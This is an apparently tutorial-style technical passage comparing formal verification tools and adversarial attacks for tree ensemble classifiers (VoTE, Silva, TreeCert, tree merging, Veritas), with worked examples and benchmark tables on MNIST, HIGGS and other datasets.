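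VoTE can also answer other questions, because the component that checks the property is separate. In *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021) trained GBDTs with 200 trees of depth 10 to imitate an early prototype of an aircraft collision avoidance system, and checked them against ten rules. One rule says that if the aircraft are far apart vertically and the last advice was a weak left turn, the system must either repeat that advice or report no conflict. They had replaced every training example that broke a rule, but VoTE still found models that broke four of the ten. Most checks took about a second per model, and the slowest took over ten minutes.

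### Silva and its completeness proof

*Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) presents a similar tool, Silva, derived from the general theory of abstract interpretation. For a given box, Silva computes an interval containing each class's possible scores. It rules out a class if another class's smallest score is above that class's largest. For example, if the intervals are 4 to 6, 0 to 2, 5 to 7 and 1 to 4, only the first and third classes remain possible. If every input in the box must get the original class, the box needs no more work. If the original class is impossible, Silva returns the box as a set of adversarial inputs. Otherwise it splits the box along the leaves of the next tree. It works first on the boxes that look most likely to contain an adversarial input.

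Ranzato and Zanella prove that this procedure is sound and complete whenever the chosen shape represents every split exactly, as boxes do for threshold splits. To be correct, their printed pseudocode must make each new box the overlap of the leaf box and the current box, and must check the boxes once more after the last tree has split them. Ranzato and Zanella criticize VoTE for having no such proof and for not returning counterexamples, but the first paper on VoTE describes returning the box that failed the check, along with its output. The 2021 paper restates the algorithm in terms of abstract interpretation.

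Ranzato and Zanella ran Silva on all 10,000 MNIST test images, with models of up to 150 trees of depth 10. They call an image *stable* if its predicted class cannot change within the radius, and *robust* if the model also classifies it correctly. For a forest of five trees of depth 5, 20.2% of the images were stable and 18.0% were robust. The model gave each of the remaining 2.2% the same wrong class everywhere within the radius.

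They also reported that Silva was usually faster than VoTE. A year later, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found the opposite. The table gives the seconds each tool needed for the test set.

| Model | Silva, 2020 test | VoTE, 2020 test | Silva, 2021 test | VoTE, 2021 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, 25 trees of depth 10 | 20 | 11 | 51 | 21 |
| Forest, 50 trees of depth 10 | 4,353 | 7,704 | 6,664 | 4,101 |
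| GBDT, 100 trees of depth 10 | 147 | 974 | 136 | 83 |
| GBDT, 150 trees of depth 10 | 9,459 | over 7 hours | 7,745 | 6,795 |

Each group found its own tool faster, but the 2021 comparison is fairer. In 2020 the two tools ran on separately trained models with different time limits. In 2021 both ran on the models Ranzato and Zanella had trained, with a limit of 60 seconds per image. Whenever both tools solved the same number of images, they reported the same number of robust ones. This suggests that the differences of up to 3.6 percentage points in the 2020 results came from the models rather than an error in either tool.

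Silva and VoTE differed much more in memory use than in speed. On a forest with 75 trees of depth 5, Silva used 51 GB and VoTE used 68 MB. VoTE finishes one box before it starts the next, so its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of trees. Silva probably needs more because it keeps many unfinished boxes at once. Low memory use also makes checking many images in parallel practical. With 32 processor cores, VoTE's time on this forest fell from 7,860 to 296 seconds, though it ran out of time on 11 more images.

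Model size is a poor predictor of these times. In Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's own experiment, VoTE took six and a half hours on a GBDT with 50 trees of depth 10 and proved 16% of the images robust. On a GBDT of the same size from the 2020 comparison, it took 5 seconds and proved 92.4% robust. Both models were about 95% accurate. A likely cause of the difference is the learning rate, which sets how strongly each new tree corrects the earlier ones. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had raised it to 0.5 in their first case studies because the default gave them poor accuracy, whereas Ranzato and Zanella kept the default.

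### A change of one grey level

VoTE and Silva check whether an adversarial input exists within a fixed radius, so finding $r^*$ with them takes a binary search. In all of their digit experiments, each pixel could change by at most 1 on the scale from 0 to 255. This is the smallest possible change to a pixel and the easiest case for a proof, because few thresholds lie that close to a pixel's value. By comparison, the average $r^*$ that Chen and colleagues computed for their model of 2s and 6s is about 14 on the same scale.

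Sensorless, a dataset with 48 features measured from electric drives, was harder for Silva. Ranzato and Zanella let every feature change by 1% of its range, and Silva took almost seven hours to check 10,000 inputs on a GBDT with only 30 trees of depth 7. It settled 99% of them within 30 seconds each, but the hardest took up to 14 minutes. The model was 99.1% accurate, and 13.7% of the inputs were robust.

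Short running times on MNIST may not carry over to other images either. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) reports that Silva was very efficient on MNIST but much slower on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. At the largest perturbation tested there, a verifier for a restricted class of ensembles took 4 seconds, and Silva took about a thousand times as long.

### Attackers written as programs

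A box describes an attacker who can change every feature independently, but it describes a shared budget badly because it can't express that a large change to one feature leaves less of the budget for the others. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, 2020) therefore represents the attacker as a small program. The program contains a list of rules, each with a condition, a permitted change and the amount of budget it uses. In the paper's experiment on census data, for example, a person who works at most 40 hours a week can add one hour, which uses 10 units of the budget. The program repeatedly applies any rule that fits within the remaining budget, and may stop at any time. A second program, made of nested if-statements, represents the decision tree. The paper's tool, TreeCert, analyses the two programs together.

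TreeCert describes the possible inputs with linear inequalities, which can link several features, and it counts how often the attacker uses each rule. Suppose an attacker of tree A starts from $(2, 2.5)$ with a budget of 10. Raising $x_1$ by up to 1 costs 5 and raising $x_2$ by up to 1 costs 4. If the attacker uses these rules $n_1$ and $n_2$ times, the altered input satisfies

$$x'_1 \le 2 + n_1, \qquad x'_2 \le 2.5 + n_2, \qquad 5n_1 + 4n_2 \le 10.$$

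The attacker can't reach the −1 leaf, because it requires $x'_1 > 3$ and $x'_2 > 4$, which would cost more than 11. The attacker can reach the +2 leaf by applying the first rule twice, at a cost of exactly 10, and so can change the prediction. A box would have to allow $x'_1$ up to 4 and $x'_2$ up to 4.5 at the same time, so it would wrongly include the −1 leaf.

TreeCert is sound but not complete. It never misses an attack, but its inequalities may allow inputs that no attacker can produce. For example, suppose an attacker can raise a person's working hours from 40 to 41 but no further, because the rule then stops applying. If the analysis tracks only how the hours relate to the number of times the attacker used the rule, it will also allow 42. An alarm therefore doesn't prove that an attack exists, and TreeCert doesn't provide an adversarial input to run through the model. Over a whole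 test set, it gives an upper bound on the error rate that the attacker can cause.

Calzavara and colleagues compared this bound with the exact error rate, which they computed by listing a sufficient set of attacks for each input. These are the results for the largest budget on each dataset:

| Dataset | Error without attack | Exact error under attack | TreeCert's bound | Share of alarms that were false |
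|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 14% | 20% | 21% | 1% |
| House prices | 10% | 18% | 19% | 8% |
| Wine quality | 24% | 38% | 40% | 5% |

The bound is close to the exact value, and the analysis always finished within an hour. Listing the attacks took about three times as long with each increase in the budget on the census data, and more than 12 hours once the budget reached 100.

These results are all for single trees. Calzavara and colleagues describe the extension to ensembles as straightforward engineering, but leave its precision and speed to future work. Precision is the greater worry, because conflicts between leaves of different trees can't arise in a single tree. An analysis that adds the trees' intervals without splitting would have the same problem as the range of −6 to +2 above, and would raise many more false alarms.

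## How do overlapping leaves give fast lower bounds for large ensembles?

Adding up each tree's highest reachable leaf value is quick, but the sum is often too high to prove anything, while checking every combination of leaves can take days. Chen and colleagues' verifier instead checks for conflicts between leaves only within small groups of trees, then adds up each group's highest total. This method is sound but incomplete, and it takes seconds on models with hundreds of deep trees.

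### A graph of leaves

The verifier starts from a graph, a set of nodes with edges between some of them. Each leaf is a node, and an edge joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so edges run only between different trees. The three-tree example has eight leaves and 21 pairs of leaves from different trees. All but four of these pairs have an edge:

| Pair without an edge | Conflict |
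|---|---|
| A, +2 and B, +2 | $x_2 \le 4$ against $x_2 > 4$ |
| A, +2 and B, +4 | $x_2 \le 4$ against $x_2 > 5$ |
| A, −1 and B, −1 | $x_2 > 4$ against $x_2 \le 4$ |
| A, −3 and C, +1 | $x_1 \le 3$ against $x_1 > 5$ |

A set of nodes is a clique if every two of them share an edge. In the example, the nine leaf combinations are the cliques with one leaf from each tree. To answer the fixed-radius question, the verifier first deletes every leaf whose box lies outside the radius. The highest score within the radius is then the highest total among the remaining cliques with one leaf per tree. At $L_\infty$ radius 2 around $(2, 2.5)$, six leaves and four such cliques remain. Their totals are all negative (−6, −3, −1 and −1), so the region is safe.

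### Why checking pairs is enough

An edge shows only that two boxes overlap, but there is a short proof that if every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a point.

With a single feature, each box is an interval $(l_k, r_k]$. Suppose every two intervals overlap, and let $l$ be the largest lower end and $r$ the smallest upper end. The interval that starts at $l$ overlaps the one that ends at $r$, so $l < r$. Every value in $(l, r]$ is greater than every $l_k$ and no greater than any $r_k$, so it lies in every interval.

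With more features, two boxes overlap only if their intervals overlap in each feature. By the argument above, all the boxes therefore share a range of values in each feature. Picking one value from each range gives a point that lies in every box. The shared region is itself a box, with these ranges as its intervals.

The last step works because a box limits each feature separately. Other shapes can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point. For example, the regions $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_2 \le 1$ both contain (0, 0), and the region $x_1 + x_2 > 2$ overlaps the first at (0, 3) and the second at (3, 0). No point lies in all three, because the sum is at most 2 wherever the first two overlap. If a tree could split on a sum of features, its leaves could have such shapes, and the graph could contain cliques that no input reaches. For convex shapes in general, Helly's theorem guarantees a common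 point only if every $d + 1$ of them share one, where $d$ is the number of features. For images of 784 pixels, that would mean checking 785 shapes at a time instead of two.

### Two quick bounds on the score

Finding the best clique exactly takes too long for large ensembles, so Chen and colleagues compute an upper bound on its total. The simplest bound ignores the edges altogether:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_{i \in S_k} v_i,$$

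where $S_k$ is the set of leaves of tree $k$ within the radius and $v_i$ is the value of leaf $i$. This is the crude sum that gave +2 at radius 2.

A better bound uses the edges between each tree and the next, with a method called dynamic programming. For each leaf $i$ of tree $k$, it computes the highest total of any path that takes one leaf from each tree up to $k$ and ends at $i$:

$$d_i = v_i + \max_{j} d_j,$$

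where $j$ runs over the leaves of tree $k-1$ that overlap leaf $i$. The bound is the highest $d_i$ in the last tree. At radius 2, with the trees in the order A, B, C, the calculation is as follows:

| Leaf | Best compatible leaf before it | Path total $d_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| A, −3 | none | −3 |
| A, +2 | none | +2 |
| A, −1 | none | −1 |
| B, −1 | A, +2 | −1 + 2 = +1 |
| B, +2 | A, −1 | +2 − 1 = +1 |
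| C, −2 | either leaf of B | −2 + 1 = −1 |

The bound is −1, which proves the region safe. But the order of the trees matters, because the method compares only adjacent trees. In the order A, C, B, it accepts the path +2, −2, +2 even though the two +2 leaves conflict, so the bound is +2 again.

### Merging trees

The verifier can also remove conflicts by merging trees. It divides the ensemble into groups of $T$ trees and lists every clique that contains one leaf from each tree in a group. To find these cliques, it intersects each leaf box of the first tree with each leaf box of the second, keeps the nonempty intersections, intersects those with the leaf boxes of the third tree, and so on. Each surviving clique becomes a new node whose value is the sum of its leaves' values.

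Merging trees A and B at radius 2 gives four nodes:

| Leaf of A | Leaf of B | Shared box | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | $x_1 \le 3$, $x_2 \le 4$ | −4 |
| −3 | +2 | $x_1 \le 3$, $4 < x_2 \le 5$ | −1 |
| +2 | −1 | $x_1 > 3$, $x_2 \le 4$ | +1 |
| +2 | +2 | none | removed |
| −1 | −1 | none | removed |
| −1 | +2 | $x_1 > 3$, $4 < x_2 \le 5$ | +1 |

The highest value is now +1. Adding the −2 from tree C gives −1, so the region is safe. The simplest bound was too high only because it paired the two +2 leaves. Over all radii, the two bounds compare as follows:

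| $L_\infty$ radius | Simplest bound | Bound with A and B merged | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| above 1, up to 1.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| above 1.5, up to 2.5 | **+2** | −1 | −1 |
| above 2.5, up to 3 | +4 | +1 | +1 |
| above 3 | +7 | +4 | +4 |

The simplest bound proves safety only up to radius 1.5, while merging A and B raises this to 2.5, which equals $r^*$. Merging a different pair would not have helped, because trees B and C have no conflicts and the only conflict between A and C involves a leaf that is out of reach until the radius exceeds 3. Chen and colleagues group the trees in the order the model stores them, so which conflicts the first merge removes depends partly on chance.

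Each merged node is again a box, so a merged group behaves like one large tree and the verifier can merge groups in the same way. After $L$ levels, each group contains up to $T^L$ of the original trees. Merging can lower the bound but never raise it, because the highest total within a group is at most the sum of its trees' highest leaves. The verifier can stop after any level and still have a valid bound. After at most $\lceil \log_T K \rceil$ levels, one group contains all $K$ trees and the bound is exact.

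Few large models reach that point. Two trees with 256 leaves each produce up to 65,536 merged nodes, and four such trees produce up to about 4.3 billion. Conflicts and a small radius remove most of these nodes, but the work can still grow exponentially from level to level. Devos and colleagues, who call the method MERGE, criticize its steps as too coarse.

### Results on nine datasets

Chen and colleagues tested the verifier on GBDTs for nine datasets, with 500 inputs each. They compared it with the MILP of Kantchelian and colleagues, the linear relaxation of that MILP, and an attack that uses only the model's output class. They ran the MILP and its relaxation on only 50 inputs where those two methods were very slow.

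The table shows average $L_\infty$ distances for six of the normally trained models, with features scaled from 0 to 1. Group size is the number of trees per group when the verifier stopped merging. Covtype is a dataset of forest types.

| Dataset | Group size | Attack (upper bound) | MILP (exact $r^*$) | Linear relaxation (lower bound) | Merging (lower bound) | Merging ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
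| covtype | 8 | 0.058 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.79 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 0.048 | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.86 |
| HIGGS | 4 | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 0.00035 | 0.0022 | 0.79 |
| ijcnn1 | 4 | 0.047 | 0.030 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.87 |
| MNIST | 4 | 0.070 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 1.00 |
| webspam | 2 | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.66 |

These are the average times per input. For merging, they include all ten steps of the binary search.

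| Dataset | Attack | MILP | Linear relaxation | Merging | MILP ÷ merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 4.76 s | 355 s | 154 s | 3.39 s | 105 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 12.2 s | 1,150 s | 898 s | 11.8 s | 97 |
| HIGGS | 3.80 s | 68 min | 50 min | 1.29 s | 3,163 |
| ijcnn1 | 2.72 s | 4.64 s | 2.67 s | 0.101 s | 46 |
| MNIST | 11.1 s | 367 s | 332 s | 5.14 s | 71 |
| webspam | 5.83 s | 47.2 s | 39.7 s | 0.404 s | 117 |

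(The paper prints a speed-up of 4.6 for ijcnn1, but its times give about 46, so one of the figures has probably lost or gained a decimal place.)

Small groups of trees were enough to give useful bounds. On HIGGS, the verifier merged 300 trees into 75 groups of four and ignored every conflict between groups, yet its lower bound was 79% of the exact distance $r^*$. Across all nine datasets, the bound was between 66% and 100% of $r^*$.

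The ratios are less precise than they look. The 1.00 for MNIST compares two averages that both round to 0.011, so the average bound could be up to about 9% below the exact average. On the four datasets with very slow MILP runs, the exact average covers 50 inputs, while the average bound from merging appears to cover all 500.

Over the nine normally trained models, the method's median speed-up over solving MILPs is 71, and on the 20-tree diabetes model the speed-up is only 3.4. The paper's abstract describes the method as hundreds of times faster, which fits HIGGS better than the typical case.

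Stopping a MILP solver early would probably not give an equally good lower bound. Branch and bound starts by solving the linear relaxation, which took 50 minutes on HIGGS and gave a bound of an eighth of the exact distance. On all nine datasets, the relaxation's bound was less than a third of the exact distance. Even on breast-cancer, with only four trees, it was 0.064, while the exact distance is 0.210. Kantchelian and colleagues' remark that their relaxations are tight in practice doesn't hold for these models.

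The attack instead overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial input. On MNIST it found adversarial inputs at an average distance of 0.070, more than six times the exact 0.011, and it took about twice as long as the merging verifier.

Chen and colleagues also applied the dynamic-programming bound to the merged groups instead of the original trees. The gain varied. On HIGGS, with groups of four, replacing the simple sum with dynamic programming raised the bound from 0.0022 to 0.0023 but increased the time from 1.29 to 22.1 seconds. On ijcnn1, dynamic programming with groups of two gave a slightly better bound than the simple sum with groups of four (0.027 against 0.026) in about half the time.

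### Results on robustly trained models

The same comparison on GBDTs trained to resist adversarial changes gave these results:

| Dataset | Attack | Exact $r^*$ | Linear relaxation | Merging | Merging ÷ exact | MILP time | Merging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.153 | 0.091 | 0.009 | 0.071 | 0.78 | 41 min | 18.0 s |
| HIGGS | 0.023 | 0.0084 | 0.00031 | 0.0063 | 0.75 | 59 min | 1.41 s |
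| MNIST | 0.367 | 0.264 | 0.019 | 0.253 | 0.96 | 615 s | 12.6 s |
| webspam | 0.048 | 0.015 | 0.0024 | 0.011 | 0.73 | 83.7 s | 0.345 s |

The lower bound from merging was about as tight as before, at 70% to 100% of the exact distance across the nine datasets. The attack came closer to the exact distance on all nine. On MNIST, its average distance was 1.4 times the exact one, compared with more than six times for the normally trained model.

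A weak bound can make such training look ineffective when it worked. On HIGGS, the exact distance tripled, from 0.0028 to 0.0084, and the merging bound rose almost as much, but the linear relaxation's bound fell from 0.00035 to 0.00031.

Chen and colleagues also varied the group size and the number of levels on two models with 20 trees each. The bound rose towards the exact distance as they added levels, and larger groups made it tighter at each level. On robustly trained ijcnn1 models, the verifier's running time grew more slowly with model size than the MILP's.

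### Other uses of the graph

The input region can be any box, not just a square or cube around $x$, so the verifier can also find features that cannot change a prediction on their own. To test a feature, the verifier lets it take any value and keeps the others fixed. In the example, if $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2$ varies, the reachable leaves are the −3 leaf of tree A, all three leaves of tree B and the −2 leaf of tree C. The simplest bound is −3 + 4 − 2 = −1, so no change to $x_2$ alone can make the class positive. Chen and colleagues tested each pixel of several MNIST images this way and found that many could each take any value without changing the prediction.

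The verifier's result applies to one input and comes with a proof, whereas the feature importance scores that tree libraries report are heuristics that describe the model as a whole, for example by averaging how much each feature's splits improved the fit during training. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the usual scores also gave some importance to more pixels than the verifier did.

*On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) uses the graph to measure how far an ensemble's output can deviate from that of a simpler reference tree. It adds the reference tree's leaves to the graph, so a clique with one leaf from every tree, including the reference tree, describes a region where both outputs are constant and their difference is easy to compute. The search builds cliques one tree at a time. For each remaining tree, it uses the compatible leaf that would make the deviation largest,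 and it abandons a partial clique if the resulting total is below the largest deviation found so far.

The fact about overlapping boxes also helps attacks. Zhang and colleagues start from a leaf combination of the wrong class and replace one leaf at a time to move closer to $x$. A replacement is possible exactly when the new leaf's box overlaps the box that the other leaves share, so the attack can check it without running the whole ensemble. The attack considers only trees whose thresholds stop the current point from moving closer to $x$, since replacing a leaf in any other tree can't reduce the distance. On the ten-class MNIST model, it found distances about twice the exact ones but took 0.237 seconds per input, compared with 375 seconds for the MILP.

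### Extending the method to other distances

Under $L_\infty$, the region within a given radius of $x$ is a box, so if leaf boxes overlap each other and each overlaps this region, they all share a point inside it. The verifier therefore only has to compare each leaf with the region once, at the start.

Wang and colleagues point out that this fails for other distances. Under $L_1$ in two dimensions, the region is a diamond, and its corners can touch two boxes whose shared part lies outside it. Take the example with an $L_1$ radius of 3:

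| Leaf or clique | Box | $L_1$ distance from $(2, 2.5)$ |
|---|---|---|
| A, −1 | $x_1 > 3$, $x_2 > 4$ | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 |
| B, +4 | $x_2 > 5$ | 2.5 |
| both | $x_1 > 3$, $x_2 > 5$ | 1 + 2.5 = **3.5** |

Some input within the radius reaches each leaf, and the two boxes overlap, but no input within the radius reaches both leaves. Together with the −2 leaf of tree C, the two leaves would give a score of +1 and a false alarm.

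Wang and colleagues fix this by computing the distance from $x$ to the shared box of each clique the verifier forms, and discarding the clique if the distance exceeds the radius. This is the same calculation as for a single leaf box, so it takes time proportional to the number of features. In the example with A and B merged, the check removes the pair above, and the highest remaining pair is worth +1. Adding −2 for tree C gives −1, so the verifier proves safety up to radius 3, the exact $r^*$ under $L_1$. Without the check, it could prove safety only up to 2.5. The verifier would still be sound, because impossible cliques can only raise the upper bound on the score, but the bound might stay too high even after every tree had been merged.

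Wang and colleagues tested the extended verifier under $L_1$ on five robustly trained ensembles of 20 trees. They merged three trees at a time over two levels, which produced three groups. The verified error is 100% minus the verified accuracy.

| Dataset | $L_1$ radius | Verified error, MILP | Verified error, merging | MILP time | Merging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 8.03% | 8.03% | 0.036 s | 0.012 s |
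| diabetes | 0.05 | 33.12% | 33.12% | 0.027 s | 0.012 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, shoes | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 0.091 s | 0.011 s |
| MNIST, 1 against 5 | 0.3 | 4.20% | 4.20% | 0.088 s | 0.011 s |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.3 | 8.60% | 8.80% | 0.098 s | 0.012 s |

Merging gave the same verified error as the MILP on four of the five datasets and differed by 0.2 percentage points on the fifth. These models are so small that the MILP needs less than a tenth of a second per input, so the results are weak evidence about ensembles with hundreds of trees, where a fast bound would be most useful. The radii are also small. On MNIST, an $L_1$ radius of 0.3 means that the changes to all 784 pixels add up to at most 30% of the range from black to white.

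## How do search methods close in on the nearest input from both sides?

Merging trees produces a lower bound on $r^*$, but it produces an adversarial input only if it runs to the end. Attacks produce adversarial inputs but don't prove a lower bound. Veritas, the algorithm that Devos and colleagues present in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, can produce both by searching through leaf combinations. It still returns valid bounds if it has to stop early.

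### Adding one leaf per tree

Veritas builds combinations of leaves by starting with none and adding one from each tree in turn. Each partial combination is a *state*. Veritas keeps a list of unfinished states and repeatedly expands the most promising one, replacing it with a new state for each leaf of the next tree whose box overlaps the box that the state's leaves share.

The ranking comes from A*, a standard search method that is also common in route planning. A state $s$ with leaves from the first $m$ trees gets the value $g(s) + h(s)$. The first part, $g(s)$, is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far. The second part is an optimistic estimate of what the remaining trees can add:

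$$h(s) = \sum_{k=m+1}^{K} \max \{\, v_i : \text{leaf } i \text{ of tree } k \text{ overlaps the box of } s \,\}.$$

Leaves outside the radius are removed beforehand, as in merging. For the three-tree example at $L_\infty$ radius 2 around $(2, 2.5)$, one expansion is enough:

| State | $g$ | $h$ | $g + h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| no leaves yet | 0 | 2 + 2 − 2 = +2 | **+2** |
| A, −3 | −3 | 2 − 2 = 0 | −3 |
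| A, +2 | +2 | −1 − 2 = −3 | **−1** |
| A, −1 | −1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | **−1** |

The first, crude estimate adds up each tree's highest leaf value. Once the search fixes a leaf in tree A, the estimate for tree B can use only leaves compatible with it. The highest estimate in the list then drops to −1, so no input in the region scores above −1 and the region is safe.

This is a proof because $h$ never underestimates what the remaining trees can add to the score. Any completion of a state must use leaves that overlap the state's box, and $h$ takes the highest such leaf in each remaining tree. It may overestimate, because the highest leaves of two remaining trees can conflict. Every leaf combination within the radius completes exactly one state in the list, so the highest estimate in the list is an upper bound on the score of the whole region. Adding a leaf never enlarges a state's box, so it never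 increases the choice of later leaves. A new state therefore never has a higher estimate than the state it came from, and the upper bound never rises.

The estimate equals the upper end of the interval that box splitting computes for a region. The methods differ in the order of work. VoTE finishes one box before it starts the next, whereas Veritas always works on the state that currently determines the upper bound. Veritas needs more memory because it has to store all unfinished states.

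At radius 2.75 the search finds an adversarial input:

| State expanded | Its estimate | New states and their estimates |
|---|---|---|
| no leaves yet | +4 | A −3: −1; A +2: −1; A −1: **+1** |
| A −1 | +1 | with B +2: −1; with B +4: **+1** |
| A −1, B +4 | +1 | with C −2: **+1** |

The last state is complete, so its value of +1 is a real score. No other state in the list has an estimate above −1, so +1 is the exact maximum. Any point in the shared box within the radius, such as $(3.5, 5.1)$, is adversarial.

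### Getting concrete inputs early

On a large ensemble, plain A* can run for a long time without completing any combination. It keeps returning to short states, whose estimates are high because they still leave out many conflicts. Devos and colleagues therefore rank states by $g(s) + w\,h(s)$, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. (They call the weight $\epsilon$, which is the radius here.) If the remaining trees can add positive amounts, a low weight lowers the ranking of states with many trees left, so the search completes a combination sooner. This combination may not be the best, but its score is a lower bound on the maximum. Veritas then raises $w$ and continues with the same list.

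Devos and colleagues state that the maximum is at most the score found divided by $w$. This fails when scores can be negative. If the search finds a score of −1 with $w = 0.5$, the formula puts the maximum at −2 or lower, which is impossible because the search has already found −1. The argument behind the formula requires $g(s) \ge 0$ for every state. One can ensure this by adding a constant to all leaves of each tree, as in the MaxSAT encoding, and subtracting the constants at the end.

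With 3 added to the leaves of tree A, 1 to those of tree B and 2 to those of tree C, the search at radius 2.75 starts as follows:

| State | Shifted $g$ | Shifted $h$ | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, −3 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| A, +2 | 5 | 0 | **5** | 5 |
| A, −1 | 2 | 5 | 4.5 | **6** |

With $w = 0.5$, the search follows the +2 leaf of tree A and completes a combination with a shifted score of 5, which is −1 after subtracting 6. The unweighted estimates of the states still in the list go up to +1, so the maximum lies between −1 and +1 and the question is still open. Raising $w$ to 0.8 sends the search to the −1 leaf of tree A. There it finds the combination that scores +1, so the two bounds meet at +1.

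These are bounds on the score at one radius. A binary search over the radius turns them into bounds on $r^*$, as with the other fixed-radius methods.

### Results on handwritten digits

Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with merging on a digit model with 50 trees of depth 5. They ran 1,260 ten-step binary searches, each for one image and one wrong digit. They limited each of the resulting 12,600 bound calculations to 10 seconds and 4 GB of memory.

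Veritas gave a tighter upper bound on the score every time. But the binary search uses only the sign of the bound, so Veritas proved a larger radius safe in only 15.5% of the searches. In the rest, the two methods ended at the same radius.

In 99% of the searches, Veritas also proved that its distance was exact. Pixel values are whole numbers, so the exact distance is known once a proof of safety and an adversarial input leave only one possible whole-number distance.

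In 98% of the bound calculations, Veritas took less time than merging to reach the best bound that merging achieved, and in 59% it was more than 1,000 times faster. These figures don't measure how long Veritas took to reach a final answer.

### Harder questions

Robustness questions are relatively easy, because a small radius excludes most leaves. Devos and colleagues also asked for the highest score under random limits on the features, which left between 10% and nearly all of the leaves reachable. They generated 2,160 such problems for each of four datasets and allowed 30 seconds per problem. They report model sizes of 25 to 500 trees, but their detailed results account for all 2,160 problems with models of at most 200 trees.

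The table shows how often each method found the exact maximum. Allstate is a dataset of insurance claims.

| Dataset | Method | 25 trees | 100 trees | 200 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | Veritas | 100% | 98.9% | 86.7% |
| | merging | 74.2% | 26.7% | 17.5% |
| Covertype | Veritas | 100% | 81.1% | 46.4% |
| | merging | 42.5% | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| Higgs | Veritas | 74.7% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
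| | merging | 16.4% | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| Allstate | Veritas | 85.8% | 13.9% | 10.0% |
| | merging | 11.1% | 4.4% | 5.3% |

Tree depth mattered as much as the number of trees. On Higgs, Veritas solved 78.3% of the problems at depth 3 and 7.5% at depth 8.

When Veritas runs out of time, how useful its answer is depends on the gap between its upper and lower bounds. Devos and colleagues found that on three of the datasets, this gap was at most 50% of the upper bound in more than 95% of cases, compared with 3% to 11% for merging. On Higgs, Veritas's gap was above 50% in 31% of cases. In a separate test with no limits on the features, Veritas failed to complete any combination for two Allstate models within two minutes, so it had no useful lower bound.

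The same search can be used for questions that aren't about small changes. It can discard any state that no permitted input reaches, so it can enforce rules such as "add at most $k$ words". For a model that predicts the views of a video, Devos and colleagues started from the words "epic" and "challenge" and searched for the added words that would raise the prediction most. Adding "album", "video" and "remix" raised it by almost five orders of magnitude. The search can also build two combinations at once and maximize the difference between their scores, for example to find two people who differ only in a protected attribute but get very different predictions.

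### Several classes at once

The digit searches above compared the original digit with one target at a time. As with VeriGB, nine such searches per image are enough to show whether the prediction can change at all, but they can mislead if the goal is to make the model predict a *particular* wrong class.

Checking the target against every rival separately doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the region contains two cells with these scores:

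| | Original class | Target | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Cell 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The target scores higher than the original class in cell 1 and higher than the third class in cell 2, so both pairwise checks return "yes", but the model doesn't predict the target in either cell. A "no" from either check would still prove that the target can't be reached.

A correct search has to maximize the target's lead over its strongest rival, which is −3 in cell 1 and −1 in cell 2. The search can still get an optimistic estimate of this maximum by estimating the lead over each rival separately, as Veritas does for a pair, and taking the smallest. On any input, the target's lead over its strongest rival is no larger than its lead over any other, so this estimate is never too low. It may be too high because the estimates for different rivals can rely on different inputs. Devos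 et al. propose an approximate heuristic search for ensembles with several classes, based on a more general form of the verification task.

### Greedy attacks and where they stop

The fast method that Kantchelian and colleagues used for adversarial boosting changes one feature at a time, so it gives upper bounds under $L_0$. Its core is a procedure they call symbolic prediction. Instead of a concrete input, it sends a set of constraints down each tree and records, for every leaf that a single feature change can reach, which feature has to change, to which interval, and by how much the tree's output changes. Adding up these records over all trees gives the effect of every possible single change. For $(2, 2.5)$, which scores −6, the result is:

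| Change | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 < x_1 \le 5$ | +5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| $x_1 > 5$ | +5 | 0 | +3 | **+2** |
| $4 < x_2 \le 5$ | 0 | +3 | 0 | −3 |
| $x_2 > 5$ | 0 | +5 | 0 | −1 |

The −1 leaf of tree A is missing because reaching it requires changing both features. The attack moves $x_1$ past 5, which happens to be the optimal $L_0$ solution.

The attack does worse when features matter only in combination. If the score is −1 everywhere except where $x_1 > 3$ and $x_2 > 4$, no single change has any effect, so the attack has nothing to guide it. As published, it stops only when the class changes, so it could run forever.

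The leaf-swapping attack by Zhang and colleagues approaches from the other side. It starts at an adversarial input and stops when no single swap gives an adversarial input closer to $x$, so its answer depends on where it starts. From $(6, 6)$, which scores +4 and whose cell lies at $L_\infty$ distance 3, it can swap the +1 leaf of tree C for the −2 leaf. The score stays positive, at +1, and the distance falls to 2.5, the exact value. From $(6, 2.5)$, the same swap makes the score negative, so the attack stops at distance 3.

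The attack can't get around the obstacle from there either, because crossing $x_2 = 4$ changes the leaves of both tree A and tree B, and the attack changes only one leaf per step. Zhang and colleagues assume that all thresholds are different, but in this example the two trees share one. They generate random starting points, so repeated runs can end at different distances.

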